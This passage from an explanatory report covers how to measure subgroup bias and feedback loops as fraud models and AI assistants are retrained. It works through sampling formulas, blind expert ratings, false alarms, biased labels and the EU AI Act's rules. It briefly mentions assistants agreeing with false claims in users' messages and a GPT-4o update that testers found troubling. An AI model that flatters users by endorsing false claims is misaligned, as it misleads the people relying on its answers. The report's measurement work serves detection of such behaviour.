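For 80,000 frauds that each have a 5% chance of release, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1,200, so the estimate will usually be within 2,400 of the true number. But for 20,000 frauds that each have a one in 10,000 chance, the standard deviation is about 14,000. The company will release two of these frauds on average, but about one time in seven it will release none and estimate that there were none.

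Stripe had this problem when it tracked its model over a moving 90-day window. The results jumped whenever a payment with a weight of 10,000 entered or left the window. A common formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives only about 1.2 for a thousand payments with a weight of 1 and a single payment with a weight of 10,000. Capping weights at 100 would steady the results, but it would count the high-scoring frauds that had a weight of 10,000 at a hundredth of their true number.

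### Blind ratings of an assistant's answers

A developer can draw conversations at random, including those that no user rated, and ask experts to judge the answers. To compare two versions of the assistant, the experts would see both versions' answers to the same message in random order. They would not know which version wrote which answer, how the user reacted or what score the reward model gave. An expert is also less likely than the user to share mistakes in the user's message, and has time to look up the facts.

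Published work on language models covers only part of this approach. Welbl and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues both used human judges to check automatic scores, but neither study repeated the ratings as a company retrained a live assistant. The clearest real example of blinding comes from fraud detection, in DWP's reviews of requests for benefit advances.

Blinding is harder with assistants because experts can recognise a version from its answers, as they soon would with the one that kept saying goodbye. Experts' standards can also change, just as Perspective's scores changed for the same text. A developer can check for this by mixing in some answers from the previous round. If the experts now judge those answers more harshly, part of any apparent decline comes from their stricter standards.

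### What to measure, and when

The team should write down the slices and metrics before the first measurement, because looking for the worst result afterwards will often turn up one that arose by chance. An insurer might track claimants under 25, and an assistant's developer might track prompts that contain a false claim. Factual and moral claims should probably be separate slices, since the preference for agreement differed so much between them in the public datasets. The metrics for a fraud model should include how often it selects people in each slice, because the hit rate in the two-group example stayed at 5% throughout.

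The team then needs two sets of independently labelled cases. One is a frozen reference set, which it collects at launch and never uses for training. The other is a fresh random sample for each measurement. The team should also keep the first version of the model and run it on both sets. The invented results below show the share of honest claimants under 25 whom the model flags for a check.

| | Reference set from launch | Fresh random sample |
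|---|---|---|
| First version | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Current version | 7.0% | 8.1% |

On the old claims, the current version flags honest claimants at a rate two percentage points higher than the first version does, so retraining changed the model. The first version's rate is one point higher on the new claims than on the old ones, so the claims changed too. Testing only on the reference set would have missed the change in the claims, and testing only the current model on a fresh sample would have mixed the two changes. The team should make the same comparison for other age groups, because a rise in every group may only mean that the insurer lowered its threshold.

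This method suits fraud models better than recommenders. A recommender's first version can't rank films released after it was trained, so a platform has to compare exposure with people's responses to randomly chosen items. An assistant's developer can reuse the same prompts, but experts have to rate the new answers each time.

Measuring subgroup results after each retraining shows when they changed. That isn't practical for a system like Composer, which Cursor can retrain every five hours, so such a system needs a fixed schedule, perhaps weekly. A fixed schedule is also useful for models that are rarely updated. When labels arrive late, the waiting time should be the same for every period compared. In Manapat's example, customers have 60 days to dispute payments. If a company waited 60 days for January's payments but only 20 for March's, March would look safer than it was.

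Comparing each version with the first matters most when bias grows slowly. Suppose the rate at which a model wrongly flags members of a group starts at 5% and rises by 0.4 percentage points per round. Each new version looks much like the one before, but after five rounds the rate is 7%.

The team should also choose thresholds for action before it sees any results. For example, it might investigate when the gap between two slices has widened by two points since launch, and return to an earlier version when it has widened by four. Some of OpenAI's testers thought the GPT-4o update felt wrong, but the company had not agreed on a result that would stop the release.

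### How many cases each slice needs

To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases. For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this is 1,825 in each slice.

Only cases that count towards a rate help to estimate it. To estimate the share of fraudulent claims a model misses, the insurer needs fraudulent claims, and a random sample of 1,825 claims contains only about 91 if the fraud rate is 5%. If the model misses about half of them, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

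Fraud is much rarer in card payments, at about one payment in 1,000 according to Stripe's *How we built it*. Estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value, or 0.01 percentage points, would require a random sample of about 384,000 payments.

Detecting a change requires a different calculation. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With separate random samples, each period needs about

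$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

cases. For a rise from 5% to 7%, that is about 2,200 per period. For a rise from 5% to 5.4%, it is about 48,000, which is why comparing each version only with its predecessor would miss slow growth. To show that one slice's rate rose by two points while another's stayed at 5%, the team needs about 4,100 cases per slice per period, because it is comparing four uncertain rates instead of two.

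Comparing two versions of a model takes far fewer cases if both run on the same ones. Suppose that, of all honest claimants, the new version flags 2.5% whom the old one did not and stops flagging 0.5% whom the old one did. The team can detect this net rise of two percentage points with about 580 honest claimants, which is a good reason to keep the first version available.

### Small slices and false alarms

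A random sample of 10,000 claimants will include about 100 cases from a subgroup that makes up 1% of claimants. At a true rate of 5%, the margin of error for that subgroup is more than four percentage points. Finding no errors in 100 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

The team can sample small slices more heavily and use weights to correct the overall figures. The IRS does something similar by dividing taxpayers into categories and sampling within each. The team can also pool several periods, as Elzayn and colleagues did with five years of research audits, but pooling hides any change within those periods. If a slice contains only 1,000 people, about 650 cases are enough for a margin of error of one percentage point at a rate of 5%, because the sample covers most of the slice. For some slices, the team will be able to detect only a large change.

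Comparing many slices produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance of at least one alarm when nothing has changed. Monthly measurements would produce about 12 false alarms a year. One solution is to divide the 5% among the 20 slices, so that each has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would then take about 4,200 cases per period instead of 2,200.

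It may be cheaper to respond to an alarm by drawing a second random sample from that slice. If nothing has changed, both samples will give an alarm only about one time in 400. The second comparison also needs a new measurement of the first version, because an unusually low result at launch could otherwise make every later version look worse.

### Burden, cost and biased labels

Random checks fall mostly on honest people. At a fraud rate of 5%, about 1,734 of 1,825 randomly checked claimants would be honest. A tax audit can be a serious burden because the IRS usually freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund while it investigates. Elzayn and colleagues note that audits can also discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. An office can reduce the harm by paying claims while it checks them and asking only for the documents it needs.

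Small offices may not make enough checks for a precise measurement. An insurer that makes 1,000 checks a year can't devote the required 1,825 to one slice. If it set aside 100 random checks a year for that slice, it could estimate a 5% rate to within about two points after five years. Even a sample this small can be useful in training, because giving independent reports just 1% of the weight in the urn model kept one area's share of checks from falling to zero.

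Releasing fraudulent payments costs money, which Manapat suggests treating as a budget, such as $10,000 a month. If each released fraud cost $50 on average and 80% of blocks were correct, the company could release about 250 blocked payments a month, about 200 of them fraudulent, and estimate the 80% to within five percentage points. That sample is large enough to assess the model as a whole but not 20 slices separately. Releasing only small payments would stretch the budget further, but large payments would then never be selected. Merchants normally bear the loss when a cardholder disputes a payment, so a company that releases suspected fraud for its own purposes ought to compensate them.

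Random selection does not correct for a biased investigator or rater. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers agree with a false claim, and raters catch 90% of these but wrongly mark 5% of the other answers. They will report a rate of 9.3%, and about half of the answers they mark will be marked wrongly. If the true rate rises to 7%, they will report 11%. Steady errors therefore distort the reported rate more than the change in it. But if raters become stricter, or make more mistakes with one group than another, their errors can look like a growing bias in the model.

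Labels can also record something other than what their name suggests. In an ordinary IRS audit by mail, a taxpayer who doesn't reply in time generally loses the disputed credit, so some of the "overclaims" in the data may only reflect a failure to reply. The random audits are more thorough, but Elzayn and colleagues accept that they also miss some underreporting, particularly among people with very high incomes.

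Reviewers should not see the risk score or know why they received a case, and they should investigate random and model-selected cases equally thoroughly. If random cases get a full investigation and model-selected cases get a quick one, the difference in results will partly reflect the difference in effort. An office can test whether scores influence its reviewers by giving the same cases to two of them and showing the score to only one.

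### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It does not yet apply. It will require developers to eliminate or minimize the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such loops.

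The start dates changed in July 2026 with European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

| High-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, or their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
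| Systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Most of the systems described earlier probably fall outside the rule. Annex III does not list film recommenders or general-purpose assistants as such. It covers credit scoring, but according to Mondaq, a legal news site, systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud are exempt. Handling health insurance claims is also outside the high-risk category for insurance, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

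Welfare offices are in a different position, because the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that flags benefit applications for fraud investigation, even though a human makes the final assessment. Amsterdam's Smart Check would therefore probably have counted as high-risk. The phrase "continues to learn" plainly covers a model that updates itself while in use. It is less clear whether it covers a system that an office replaces each year with a newly trained and tested version, although annual retraining can create the same feedback loop.

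Article 15(4) does not require random audits, subgroup measurements or any other specific method. The rest of the article requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lives and their developers to declare how accurate they are. The insurer in the two-group example could have met an overall accuracy target in every round. The Act also requires developers to monitor systems after release, partly because some systems keep learning, according to a passage reproduced by AI Act Explorer.

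Subgroup measurement often requires sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health. The 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which lets developers and users of AI systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems that are not high-risk, the article mentions outputs that influence later inputs as a particular reason to do so, but it creates no duty to look for bias. Developers and users may process the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. These limits could make it difficult to keep a frozen reference set that records ethnicity, although a team could still track age and sex, which European data protection law does not treat as special categories.
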